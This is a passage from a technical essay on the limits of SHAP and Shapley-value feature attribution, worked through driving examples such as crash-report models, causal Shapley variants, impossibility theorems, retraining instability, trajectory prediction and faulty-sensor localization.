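- The data come from an acyclic causal graph and reflect exactly the dependencies that the graph implies.
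- The model reproduces the true probabilities of the outcome given the features.
- No relevant variable is missing.
- None of the features is a consequence of the outcome.

The last condition is often easy to check. For example, an engineer who predicts crashes can leave out airbag deployment. The third is much harder to meet on a road. Cheng and colleagues extend their analysis to some missing causes and accept an observed "proxy" as a suitable substitute for an unobserved cause. In the model that lacks the time of day, the software version is such a proxy, because the night shift determines which version runs. The version can stand in for darkness when predicting failures, but replacing it will not change how dark the road is.

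Some disagreements about whether a feature "matters" disappear once we specify what that means. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate several ways in which a feature can be irrelevant. The prediction function may not depend on it, it may carry no statistical information about the outcome, it may not improve the best achievable prediction, or changing it may not affect the outcome. The version-only model's predictions depend on the software version, which is statistically associated with failures. Once the time of day is known, the version carries no further information about failures and cannot improve the prediction. Changing the version has no effect on failures, whether or not the time of day is known.

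### SHAP on crash reports

Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (September 2026) applies SHAP to the reports on automated driving systems from July 2021 to June 2025. Removing duplicates and incomplete records reduced the 2,295 rows to 1,477 crashes. In 1,336 of them nobody was hurt, in 109 the worst injury was minor, and in 32 it was moderate, serious or fatal. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) explains that the injury level is the highest that the reporting company lists as confirmed or alleged.

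The model predicts the injury class from 14 features, such as the weather, the speed limit and what each party was doing before the crash. Because injuries are rare in the data, the researchers added synthetic injury crashes to the training set, keeping only those that several other models classified as credible. The movement of the other party ranked highest for crashes with no injuries or minor ones, and the posted speed limit ranked highest for those with more severe injuries.

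A SHAP ranking can describe a model exactly even when the model predicts poorly. The study reports that the model behind its ranking for severe injuries classified none of the severe crashes in the test data correctly. It found under 18% of the crashes with minor injuries, up from 12% without the screening of synthetic crashes. Its overall accuracy was 87.4%, whereas labeling every crash "no injury" would be right about 90% of the time. Its recall averaged 37.7% across the three classes, compared with 33.3% for always predicting the same class.

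The researchers also computed partial dependence, which sets one feature to the same value in every test record and averages the predictions. This is the marginal value function for a single known feature. The predicted probability of a severe injury was about 1.0% at speed limits up to 35 mph, 2.4% at 40–45 mph and 2.7% at 50 mph or more. The last figure assigns a limit of at least 50 mph to every test record, which would include crashes in parking lots. The increase fits the physics of collisions, as the researchers observe, and this fit makes a causal reading plausible. But the calculation would produce a similar curve if fast roads merely had more of some other, unrecorded danger.

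The paper treats lighting and time as indicators of context rather than direct causes, and suggests that the effect of mileage may reflect where and how much the cars drive. It also notes that the reports lack traffic density, the exact geometry of the conflict and the state of the driving system before impact. It describes the results as "model sensitivity under the available records" and calls for exposure measures, meaning data on how much the vehicles drive in each condition. For example, about 72% of the crashes happened where the limit was 25–35 mph, but without knowing how much of the driving took place on such roads, we can't tell whether the roads are dangerous or the cars simply use them often.

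The data also contain only crashes that somebody reported. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 minor collisions, and 100 of each company's collisions injure someone. The first company reports everything. The second reports every injury but only half of the harmless collisions. In the data, 10% of the first company's crashes involve an injury (100 of 1,000), compared with 18% of the second company's (100 of 550). A model trained on these data would correctly predict a higher injury rate for the second company's reported crashes, and SHAP would correctly attribute the difference to the company, even though the two fleets are equally safe.

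In this example, reporting is a "collider", a variable with two or more causes, because the company and the injury both affect whether a crash enters the file. Company and injury are unrelated among all collisions but become related among reported ones. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) analyzes how such collider bias distorts Shapley values in general. The 14 features in the crash study do not include the company, but vehicle age and mileage could partly stand in for it, and the study mentions reporting conditions as a possible explanation for those features' scores. Adding more columns about the reported crashes would not necessarily help, because the file does not contain the unreported collisions.

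### Adding a causal graph

Several methods are meant to make Shapley values more causal by adding knowledge of how the features affect each other. They need different amounts of causal information and are used to answer different questions.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the causal value function and argues that the marginal version captures only a feature's direct effect on the model and overlooks the feature's causes. In its example, a hypothetical model for predicting bicycle rentals receives the season and the temperature but uses only the temperature. The marginal method gives a 13°C day the same explanation in fall and winter, although 13°C is cool for fall and warm for winter. With a causal graph, the season receives credit for its influence on temperature. If the full graph is unknown, a version of the method needs only the causal order of groups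 of features.

The method also splits each score into a direct and an indirect part. If rain causes low contrast, rain's score of 1/4 is entirely indirect, because rain influences the network only through contrast. Low contrast has a direct score of 1/4. An engineer who knew only the totals could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network uses the rain signal.

Asymmetric Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues credit to Frye and colleagues, instead allow features to join only in orders where causes come before their effects. If rain causes low contrast, rain always joins first and receives the whole 1/2, while contrast gets nothing. This may suit someone looking for the first event in a chain, and it requires only a partial causal order. But the original version still fills in missing features conditionally. If rain and low contrast merely share a common cause, neither has to come first,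 and rain again gets 1/4 for an effect it does not have.

DAG-SHAP, the method in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), scores each arrow of the graph and gives a feature the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows. It needs a complete acyclic graph of the features. It switches on the actual value along one arrow at a time, with arrows into a feature always switched before arrows out of it. In the rain example, the arrow from rain to contrast accounts for the entire change, so rain gets 1/2 and contrast gets nothing.

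DAG-SHAP's advantage over the asymmetric method appears when two features act jointly. Suppose a network outputs 1 only if both rain and low contrast are present, and each occurs independently on half of the drives. When both are present, the output exceeds its average by 3/4, and ordinary Shapley values give each feature 3/8. Suppose the engineer's graph also has an arrow from rain to low contrast that has no effect in these drives. The asymmetric method then always adds rain first, which gives rain 1/4 and contrast 1/2. DAG-SHAP can add rain's direct arrow to the output before or after contrast's, which gives rain 1/3 and contrast 5/12. Heskes and colleagues criticized asymmetric values because arrows with no effect can change them. DAG-SHAP has the same weakness in a milder form, whereas causal Shapley values stay at 3/8 each.

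All three methods require someone to provide causal knowledge. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the causal graph from the data instead. It starts by connecting every pair of variables, removes connections between variables that are statistically independent given others, and orients as many of the remaining connections as it can. It then estimates how strongly each feature affects the real outcome, multiplies the feature's Shapley value by its share of the total strength, and rescales the results so they add up to the difference in the model's output.

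This is convenient when nobody knows the graph, but data often cannot determine one. If rain and low contrast always coincide, no statistical test can show which causes the other, or whether a weather front causes both. The rescaling can also fail. Suppose two features have Shapley values of +0.3 and −0.2, and their shares of the causal strength are 0.4 and 0.6. The products are +0.12 and −0.12, which sum to zero, so no rescaling can make them sum to the required 0.1. With shares of 0.3 and 0.7, the products are +0.09 and −0.14, and rescaling turns them into −0.18 and +0.28. These scores sum to 0.1, but they no longer describe the model, because the feature that raised the output now appears to have lowered it.

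Martin and Haufe address collider bias. Suppose a diagnostic system estimates whether a camera lens is dirty from two signals, image blur and rain. Lenses are dirty 20% of the time, it rains independently half the time, and either dirt or rain blurs the image. If the image is blurred and the weather is unknown, the probability of a dirty lens is 33%. If it is also known to be raining, the probability falls back to 20%, because the rain already explains the blur. Conditional Shapley values give blur +6.7 percentage points and rain −6.7, and a reader might wrongly conclude that rain keeps the lens clean.

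Their remedy, cc-Shapley, only observes the feature it scores but sets the features that form its context by intervention. Blur that is set artificially carries no information about the weather or the lens, so rain gets a score of zero, while blur keeps its +6.7. The two scores add up to 6.7 points even though the estimate with both signals equals the average of 20%, so cc-Shapley is not additive in this example. It also does not measure the effect of changing the feature it scores, since sharpening the image would not clean the lens. In the software example with the time of day included, cc-Shapley would still give the old version +0.45 points, because it removes collider bias but not confounding.

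The other methods do not correct the original software model either. When the version is the only feature, causal Shapley values, asymmetric values, DAG-SHAP and Causal SHAP all give "old" +0.9 points, because they divide up the model's prediction, which is 3.4%. A related method, do-Shapley, replaces the prediction with the real outcome, as Sun and colleagues explain. It would use 2.5%, the failure rate if the old version were installed everywhere, and give the version a score of zero. But the engineer needs the graph and the records of when each drive took place to obtain that figure, and can use them to calculate the effect of an update directly. The Shapley formula adds only a way of dividing credit when several features contribute.

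These methods are easier to apply to crash tables than to camera images. Martin and Haufe note that a causal graph assumes each variable has the same meaning throughout the data. A column for rain meets this assumption, but a given pixel may show a pedestrian in one frame and the road surface in the next.

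## What one number per feature leaves out

A single score per feature can be the wrong tool even for studying only how a network responds to its inputs. An additive score is a feature's share of the difference between this output and the baseline output. Engineers often want to know instead, for example, what the network would have done if the car had been a little slower, and they may not be able to work that out from the score.

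### Three networks and two scores

Suppose a network computes a braking score from the car's speed alone. The car is traveling at 50 km/h, and the baseline is a reference drive at 30 km/h. In each of the three possible networks below, the score changes linearly between the speeds shown.

| Network | 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 50 km/h | 55 km/h | Attribution to speed at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
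| A | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.4 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.4 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.3 |

Networks A and B have the same attribution, but slowing to 45 km/h lowers the braking score in A and raises it in B. Networks A and C respond identically to any speed between 45 and 55 km/h, yet their attributions have opposite signs.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every attribution method with two properties. A method is *complete* if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, so that its scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where the average is over the baseline. A method is *linear*, in their sense, if it treats separate parts of a model separately: when f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. For such a sum, the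 two properties leave only one possible score,

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)].

Integrated gradients and the marginal version of SHAP have both properties.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values of the feature outside the range the engineer is asking about, as 30 km/h lies outside 45–55 km/h. Second, for any behavior inside that range, the class of possible models must include one that behaves that way there and follows straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this, because the common ReLU networks are made of linear pieces.

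Now suppose an engineer has a rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, whether a network's output rises or falls with speed near 50 km/h. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability, over all networks whose output rises in a given way, that it answers "rises". Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all networks whose output falls in a given way, that it answers "falls". The theorem states that

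specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Random guessing already achieves this trade-off. A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 50%, and always answering "falls" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

The proof generalizes the table to any behavior near 50 km/h and any attribution value. We can keep the network's behavior in that range and tilt the line outside it until the average output over the baseline produces the chosen attribution. A rising network and a falling one can therefore have the same attribution. If the rule answers "falls" with probability p given that attribution, it is right about the falling network with probability p and about the rising one with probability 1 − p. Its sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, so their sum is at most 1.

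Asking about smaller changes in speed does not help, because the attribution still depends on the network's output at 30 km/h. The gradient, the slope of the output at the actual input, does answer the question for small enough changes. A score of zero does not show that speed has no effect. If network A's output were 0.6 at 30 km/h, speed would score zero even though the output still rises with speed near 50 km/h. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that made this mistake by taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result.

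### How often the sign is wrong

Since the theorem concerns the worst case, networks like B could in principle be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examine a family of models that is too simple for the theorem to cover. One member has a single feature and the formula f(x) = ax² − x, where a is a constant. Let the baseline have mean 0 and mean square 0.6. At x = 1 the output is a − 1 and the average output is 0.6a, so completeness alone requires an attribution of

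(a − 1) − 0.6a = 0.4a − 1.

The slope at the same point is 2a − 1. With a = 1, the attribution is −0.6 and the slope is +1. Someone who took the negative score to mean that the feature is reducing the output would lower x to raise the output. But lowering x to 0.9 changes the output from 0 to −0.09, whereas raising it to 1.1 changes the output to +0.11. The attribution is still correct as a comparison, because the output of 0 is 0.6 below average.

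The two signs disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5. If a follows a standard normal distribution, they disagree about 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this figure is between 25% and 50% for the whole family axⁿ − x if the baseline average of xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1.

They also tested real networks on eight standard data sets. Five were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, protein location and the age of abalone) and three were collections of small images. For each data set, they trained ten neural networks that differed only in random seed and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and reran the network to find its true behavior.

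The experiments tested attributions on two tasks. The recourse task was to determine whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. The spurious-feature task was to determine whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature, as when checking whether a medical network relies on a watermark in an X-ray. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, methods that examine the network only near the actual input sometimes did much better. These included the gradient and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for nearby inputs. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

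The results on tabular data are more relevant to engineers than those on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, and few people investigating a driving failure would ask what happens when one pixel becomes 10% brighter. These tests also computed SHAP with an approximation that hides blocks of pixels.

### Asking the network directly

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because dividing a feature's score by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline mean gives the feature's exact coefficient. The proof also covers only the marginal version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version, but it would need a different proof.

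Rerunning the network with the change in question is more useful. One extra run at 45 km/h distinguishes network A from network B. An engineer can also do this with SHAP by using the same scene, with only the speed changed to 45 km/h, as the baseline. SHAP then attributes the entire difference between the two runs' outputs to speed (+0.05 for A and −0.05 for B), but this adds nothing to what the runs already showed.

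More open-ended questions require more runs of the network. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten features that can all change by up to 5%, such as ten pixels of a watermark, and a network whose output cannot change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs at random points are enough to detect an output change of more than 1% with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so it helps to ask about only a few. The theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients still holds for networks whose output is limited in this way.

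### Rankings that change with retraining

Suppose a braking network receives the distance to the vehicle ahead from both a camera and a lidar, and the two readings almost always agree. Because training is partly random, one run may produce a network that relies mostly on the camera and another may produce one that relies mostly on the lidar. Both brake equally well in normal driving. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name Rashomon effect for cases like this, where many different models perform about equally well.

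*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model being explained gives it the higher average attribution. A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. A complete ranking decides every pair without ties; the term doesn't refer here to scores adding up. These requirements conflict because a complete ranking has to put either the camera or the lidar first. If it puts the camera first, stability requires the same order for the network that relies on the lidar, and the ranking is then unfaithful to that network. The same argument applies if the lidar comes first.

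The theorem requires only that training can produce both kinds of network. In practice, reversals are common when two features are highly correlated and about equally important. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models (sequences of small decision trees, each correcting the previous ones) on a breast-cancer data set. Two measurements of size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%.

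Overall, 37% of the feature pairs in that data set swapped in more than a tenth of comparisons. Some of this instability arose because the test data differed between models, and the share fell to 23% when every model had the same training and test data. Among neural networks it was 87%. Sampling error in SHAP explains little of that, since recomputing SHAP for one fixed network with different samples made only 11% of pairs unstable. In a survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had at least one correlated pair that swapped in more than a tenth of comparisons.

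Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of many retrained models and reporting a tie when the average does not separate two features. This can take a lot of training, since averages over 25 models still disagreed about 30% of the time for the two size measurements. Averages over 50 never disagreed, but only 50 models existed, so those averages presumably all used the same ones. Conditional SHAP does not avoid the problem when two features have equal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph.

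Whether to average attributions over several networks depends on the question. If the lidar fails and a car crashes, it matters whether the network in that car relied on the lidar, and an average over other networks would hide this. An average is better for general questions, such as which sensor matters most for braking.

### Equally accurate models of the same scenes

*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) measured the Rashomon effect on driving data. It used 2,131 short scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, in which human annotators had marked the objects relevant to the driver's decision. The models received descriptions of the relations between pairs of objects over five frames, rather than camera images. These relations included relative position, relative movement and whether the objects were "close" or "very close". Each model predicted the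 recording car's action, such as steering left at normal speed, and identified the object most relevant to that action. The paper then used SHAP to rank that object's features.

They compared 100 boosted-tree models, whose performance differed by no more than 2%, and 32 graph neural networks, which process all the objects in a scene together. The 32 networks were those, out of 116, that performed within 5% of the best. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

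| Models | W, all predictions | W, correct object only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 boosted-tree models | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 32 graph networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For the trees, a W of 0.32 means that the rankings from two randomly chosen models have an average correlation of about 0.31, compared with only about 0.04 for the graph networks. The right-hand column is the fairer test of the explanations, because models that pick different objects may also be ranking the features of different objects. But scenes in which only a few graph networks chose the right object could account for some of their increase from 0.07 to 0.14, because W tends to be higher when it compares fewer rankings.

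The models' reported agreement on the first few features is little evidence that the top of the ranking is more stable. Spieker and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure whether the models agreed on which features belong among the top k. They report values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the tree models' most influential features, which they call reassuring. But their version of kappa assumes that chance alone would put a feature in the top group half the time. With 42 features, models that chose at random would score about 0.91 for the top feature, 0.58 for the top five and 0.27 for the top ten. Some of the tree models' agreement is probably real, because it held up better than the graph networks' as k increased.

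Spieker and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. A scene may contain several equally good reasons for an action, as when a person is on the crosswalk and a ball is rolling into the road. Or the models may have enough spare capacity to represent the same predictions in many ways. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Correlated features probably contribute too, since two objects that are close in one frame are usually still close in the next.

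If a hundred models predict a driver's braking equally well but rank the features of the scene differently, the accuracy of one model is not much evidence that its top feature made the driver brake. SHAP may still have described each model correctly.

### When either cause would have been enough

In the example of two radars that can each trigger the brakes, each radar got half the credit. Other designs produce the same scores.

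| How the network combines the radars | Score of each radar | Braking output if one radar is silent | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either report triggers full braking | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |
| Full braking requires both reports | 1/2 | 0 | +1 |
| Each report adds half the braking force | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The baseline is a scene in which neither radar reports anything and the output is 0. Losing one radar makes no difference in the first design but disables the brakes in the second. An engineer with only the two scores could not tell which design was in the car.

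The first row is a case of *overdetermination*, in which several causes are present and each is sufficient. Each cause's share shrinks as the number of such causes grows. If any one of ten radars can trigger the brakes, each scores only 1/10, and an engineer who removed every input with a score that low would remove all ten. Likewise, if two faults are each enough to cause a crash, each scores 1/2, although repairing only one would not have prevented the crash.

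*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty et al., 2026) distinguishes overdetermination from *preemption*, in which one cause prevents another from acting. In its example, a bank checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. SHAP divides the blame roughly evenly between her gender and her credit, although the bank never looked at her credit. A test that changes one factor at a time identifies neither as a cause, because the bank would also have rejected a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit.

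An emergency brake could work like this bank and check the radar only after the camera has detected a pedestrian. Suppose that on one drive the camera misses a pedestrian, the radar is dead, and the car does not brake. An attribution against a baseline in which both sensors work assigns half the blame to the camera's miss and half to the dead radar. A different brake that always checked both sensors, and required both to detect the pedestrian, would produce the same outputs for the same inputs. A method that uses only inputs and outputs therefore cannot show that the radar played no part in this failure.

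Halpern's definition of actual causality uses the intermediate steps. It lets us hold some facts of the case fixed while we change a possible cause. Here we hold fixed that no radar check failed, since none took place. If the camera had flagged the pedestrian and no radar check had failed, the car would have braked, so the camera's miss is a cause. Repairing the radar would not change the outcome, whichever facts of the case we held fixed, so the dead radar is not a cause. The definition identifies what caused the failure but not every repair needed, because even with a working camera, the dead radar would still have prevented the car from braking.

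Urbaniak and colleagues turn this test into a graded score by averaging over many choices of which facts to hold fixed. They apply it to a version of the bank that occasionally breaks its own rules. Alice's credit gets a higher score than her gender (0.240 to 0.210) when the calculation holds no intermediate facts fixed, but a lower one (0.199 to 0.263) when it can also hold fixed whether she failed a credit check. The method needs a probabilistic causal model of the whole system, including its intermediate steps, which is much more than SHAP requires.

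### Interaction indices

The last column of the radar table is an *interaction index*, which gives a number to a pair of features. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, define it as

I(i, j) = φ(i and j as one player) − φ(i with j absent) − φ(j with i absent),

where φ is the Shapley value. If either radar can trigger the brakes, the pair adds 1 and each radar also adds 1 without the other, so the index is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If braking requires both, neither adds anything alone and the index is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. A negative index indicates that the features duplicate each other, and a positive one that they work together. For glare and speed in the earlier example, the index is 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is exactly the joint effect that their Shapley values had split equally.

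The index still cannot distinguish preemption from overdetermination, because it uses the same inputs and outputs as the scores. It also involves many more numbers, since thirty road users form 435 pairs. Some effects appear only in groups of three or more, so a complete account would require a number for every possible group, which is as unmanageable as computing exact Shapley values.

Yamauchi and colleagues avoid most of this work with VX-CODE, a method for object detectors, the networks that draw boxes around objects and label them. VX-CODE starts with a blank image and adds the patch that best restores the original detection. It then keeps adding whichever patch helps most in combination with those already present. It scores each candidate by how much the new box overlaps the original one and how similar their class probabilities are. A version that needs more computation adds two or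 more patches at a time, which can find patches that are useful only together.

One test of VX-CODE used a detector with a known flaw. In 70% of its training images, a square marker appeared just outside the upper right corner of the object's box, and the detector learned to use both the marker and the object. When it detected an airplane, two of the existing methods highlighted only the marker, another highlighted almost the whole box, and VX-CODE picked out both the marker and the airplane. When an ordinary detector mistook a dog for a bird, VX-CODE highlighted the sky around the dog. When that detector put a bicycle's box in the wrong place, VX-CODE highlighted the face and legs of a person next to the bicycle.

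The planted marker is the best evidence here because the researchers knew how they had biased the detector. They also report improvements of up to about 19% on standard tests that add or remove patches in order of importance and track the detection score. But VX-CODE chooses patches to raise or lower that score as quickly as possible, so it should do well on these tests almost by design.

The order in which VX-CODE adds patches also doesn't reliably reveal redundant causes. If either of two patches is enough to produce a false detection, VX-CODE adds one early and may leave the other until near the end, because the second contributes almost nothing once the first is present. An engineer who masked only the early patch would still get the false detection.

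## Attribution tested on driving models and sensors

Networks that predict a vehicle's path usually receive the recent motion of that vehicle and its neighbors, because drivers react to each other. In 2021, *You Mostly Walk Alone* used Shapley values to check whether leading networks had learned to use the neighbors' motion, and found that they mostly had not on the usual benchmarks.

The researchers divided the network's prediction error among its input features, so a feature scored well if it improved the forecast. Because few neighbors matter at any one time, they kept only the highest neighbor score in each scene and averaged these scores over all scenes. As a control, they inserted a road user from another scene or another time, who could not have influenced the target. On nuScenes and two datasets of mostly pedestrian traffic, the target's own past motion received almost all the credit.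 The best real neighbor scored close to zero, about the same as the inserted one. Removing all neighbors left the average error of one network, Trajectron++, unchanged on nuScenes to two decimal places.

A score near zero could mean that the networks cannot learn interactions or that the recordings contain few worth learning. To distinguish these explanations, the team also trained networks on tracking data from professional basketball, where players constantly react to each other. On this data, real neighbors scored well above random ones, and removing the real neighbors raised Trajectron++'s error by 36%. The networks could evidently learn interactions when doing so improved their predictions.

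These scores address the model question because they describe what the networks use. Small Shapley values do not show that drivers in the nuScenes recordings ignored each other, and the paper warns against that inference. It treats a positive score as a sign of real influence only under further assumptions, including that there is no unobserved common cause. A red light that stops two cars would violate this assumption, since each car's braking would help predict the other's.

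### Helpful and harmful neighbors

Jost and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2026 with newer networks and found that neighbors do affect the predictions, sometimes improving them and sometimes making them worse. They compared each network's error with all neighbors present, with only those that had helped according to their Shapley values, and with none. The figures below are average errors in meters for the best of several predicted paths and can't be compared between the two data sets.

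| Network and data | All neighbors | Helpful neighbors only | No neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |

Jost and colleagues conclude that the neighbors' good and bad influences nearly cancel out. This fits QEANet, whose error falls by 6% with all the neighbors and by 14% with only the helpful ones. It does not fit the Waymo results, where neighbors reduce MTR's error by 22% and the harmful ones add almost no error. The middle column also overstates the benefit of the helpful neighbors, because the researchers identified them using the path the vehicle actually took. Selecting neighbors in hindsight would reduce the error even if each one's influence were random.

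The team trained QEANet five times with different random seeds, and the five networks' results on which neighbors helped matched barely more often than chance. Repeated runs of a single network gave consistent results, so the differences came from training, as they did among the equally accurate models that Spieker and colleagues compared.

The team also compared MTR's scores with human judgments from *CausalAgents* (2022). Five people had labeled each Waymo scene, and a neighbor counted as causal if any of them thought it might affect the automated vehicle's driving. The causal neighbors were only slightly more likely than chance to improve MTR's predictions, and the others were no more likely than chance. Jost and colleagues infer that the network does not prioritize the relevant neighbors.

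In their own removal test, however, taking out the causal neighbors changed MTR's error by an average of 62%, compared with 13% for taking out the others, although there are usually more of the others. The two results are compatible because the first is based only on whether each score is positive or negative, so a trivial influence counts as much as a large one. MTR seems to depend more on the neighbors that people consider relevant, even though many of them make its predictions worse.

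### Interference between tasks

Shen, Taş and colleagues (2025) used SHAP in *Divide and Merge* to investigate a weakness of UniAD, an end-to-end driving network with recognizable perception, prediction and planning stages. Developers first train UniAD to detect and track objects and map the road, then train all its tasks together. The second step makes tracking worse. The standard accuracy score fell from 0.374 to 0.354, and the network confused one object's identity with another's 1,381 times, up from 816.

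UniAD represents each object as 256 numbers, which must encode both what the object is and how it moves. The team suspected that predicting motion six seconds ahead was displacing the information needed to recognize objects. They computed SHAP values for the 256 numbers, with the object's classification as the output, before and after the second training step. The credit was spread fairly evenly over the numbers before that step and concentrated in fewer of them afterwards, which is consistent with the team's suspicion.

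But other explanations are possible. For example, longer training might have taught the classifier to rely on its best features. The scores also don't show that the numbers the classifier stopped using now encode motion, because the scores measure only how much each number contributed to the classification.

Redesigning the network provides better evidence. Shen and colleagues gave each object separate lists for appearance and motion, which exchange only positions, and let object detection and mapping share more information. In the redesigned network, the second training step barely changed the tracking score, from 0.394 to 0.393. UniAD's standard training uses five video frames per sample in the first step and three in the second, which by itself harms tracking, so they used three in both to remove this confounder. The same redesign nearly eliminated the performance loss in a second driving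 network, SparseDrive.

Separating the lists did not improve tracking by itself, however. A version with improved mapping but no separate motion lists scored 0.382 for tracking. Adding the lists without the exchange of positions lowered the score to 0.339, and adding the exchange raised it to 0.393. The SHAP values could not have predicted this because they described only the original design. Comparing the retrained versions showed how design changes affect the frequency of tracking errors, at least on the nuScenes recordings.

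### Blaming the healthy sensor

Nobody knew the correct attribution in these studies. In simulations of faulty sensors, researchers know which sensor failed. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, examine proposals to find a faulty or hacked sensor by its Shapley value. The sensors are the players, and the value function measures how surprising their readings would be in normal operation:

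v(S) = −ln p(x_S),

where p is the probability density of those readings when every sensor works. The engineer flags a sensor if its Shapley value exceeds a threshold.

A much simpler test uses v(i), the surprise of sensor i's reading on its own, which is one term in the Shapley sum. If the sensors vary independently, their densities multiply and the logarithms add, so sensor i adds exactly v(i) to every group it joins, and its Shapley value is v(i). With 20 sensors, the full calculation needs over a million subsets and produces the same number as that one term. The two tests had identical error rates in simulations of 20 million readings.

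Sensors on a car are rarely independent, because they observe the same road. Suppose two sensors measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, and their readings have a correlation ρ of 0.8. Let x₁ and x₂ be the readings, expressed as the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the readings follow a normal distribution, then apart from constants

v(1) = x₁²/2, v(2) = x₂²/2,

v(1,2) = (x₁² + x₂² − 2ρx₁x₂) / (2(1 − ρ²)),

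and the first sensor's Shapley value is

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) + v(1,2) − v(2)].

If the first sensor works and reads exactly its average, while a fault pushes the second away from its average, the first sensor's Shapley value is ρ²x₂² / (4(1 − ρ²)), or about 0.44x₂². This value grows with the size of the second sensor's fault.

| Faulty sensor's reading (standard deviations from mean) | Shapley value of healthy sensor | Shapley value of faulty sensor | Healthy sensor's own surprise, v(1) |
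|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 23.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 44.4 | 94.4 | 0 |

In normal operation each Shapley value averages 0.5, so an engineer who flags values above 4 would flag both sensors for the two larger faults. In simulations by Blum and colleagues, the probability of blaming the healthy sensor approached one as the fault grew. This happens because an average reading from one sensor is unlikely given an extreme reading from the other, and the Shapley formula assigns part of that disagreement to each sensor. The single-term test avoids this error because v(1) does not depend on the second sensor's reading.

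The healthy sensor still ranks below the faulty one in the table. Subtracting the two Shapley formulas gives φ₂ − φ₁ = v(2) − v(1), so with two sensors the Shapley ranking always matches the ranking by individual surprise. An engineer who knows that exactly one sensor has failed could use either ranking. With three or more correlated sensors, the two rankings can differ.

Individual surprise scores can also miss a fault. If one sensor reads 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and the other 1.5 below, neither reading is unusual by itself. But if the sensors have a correlation of 0.8, a pair at least this surprising occurs only about once in 77,000 normal pairs. The joint score v(1,2) detects the problem, but both Shapley values are 5.6, so they cannot indicate which sensor is wrong.

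In *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, Fang and Blum (2026) assume the engineer has more information. Only the first sensor can fail, and in the simplest case the fault adds a known amount to its reading. The value function becomes the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the readings are with and without the fault. If the sensors are independent, the single term again does as well as the full sum. If they are correlated, the tests differ, and the Shapley value benefits from using the second sensor as a reliable reference.

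Fang and Blum conclude that the Shapley test outperforms the single-term test when the correlation is strongly positive and does worse when it is strongly negative. The second claim appears to be wrong. Reversing the sign of the second sensor's scale turns a negative correlation into a positive one without changing the first sensor's Shapley value, so the test must perform equally well in both cases. One of their simulated error rates, about 3% for a fault of 1.5 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.8, is also lower than any test can achieve. For that case, with the fault present half the time, direct calculation gives error rates of 22.7% for the single term, 11.9% for the Shapley value and 10.6%, the theoretical minimum, for the joint score v(1,2). The Shapley formula averages the joint score with the single term, which makes it slightly less accurate than the joint score alone.

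### Planted shortcuts and known bugs

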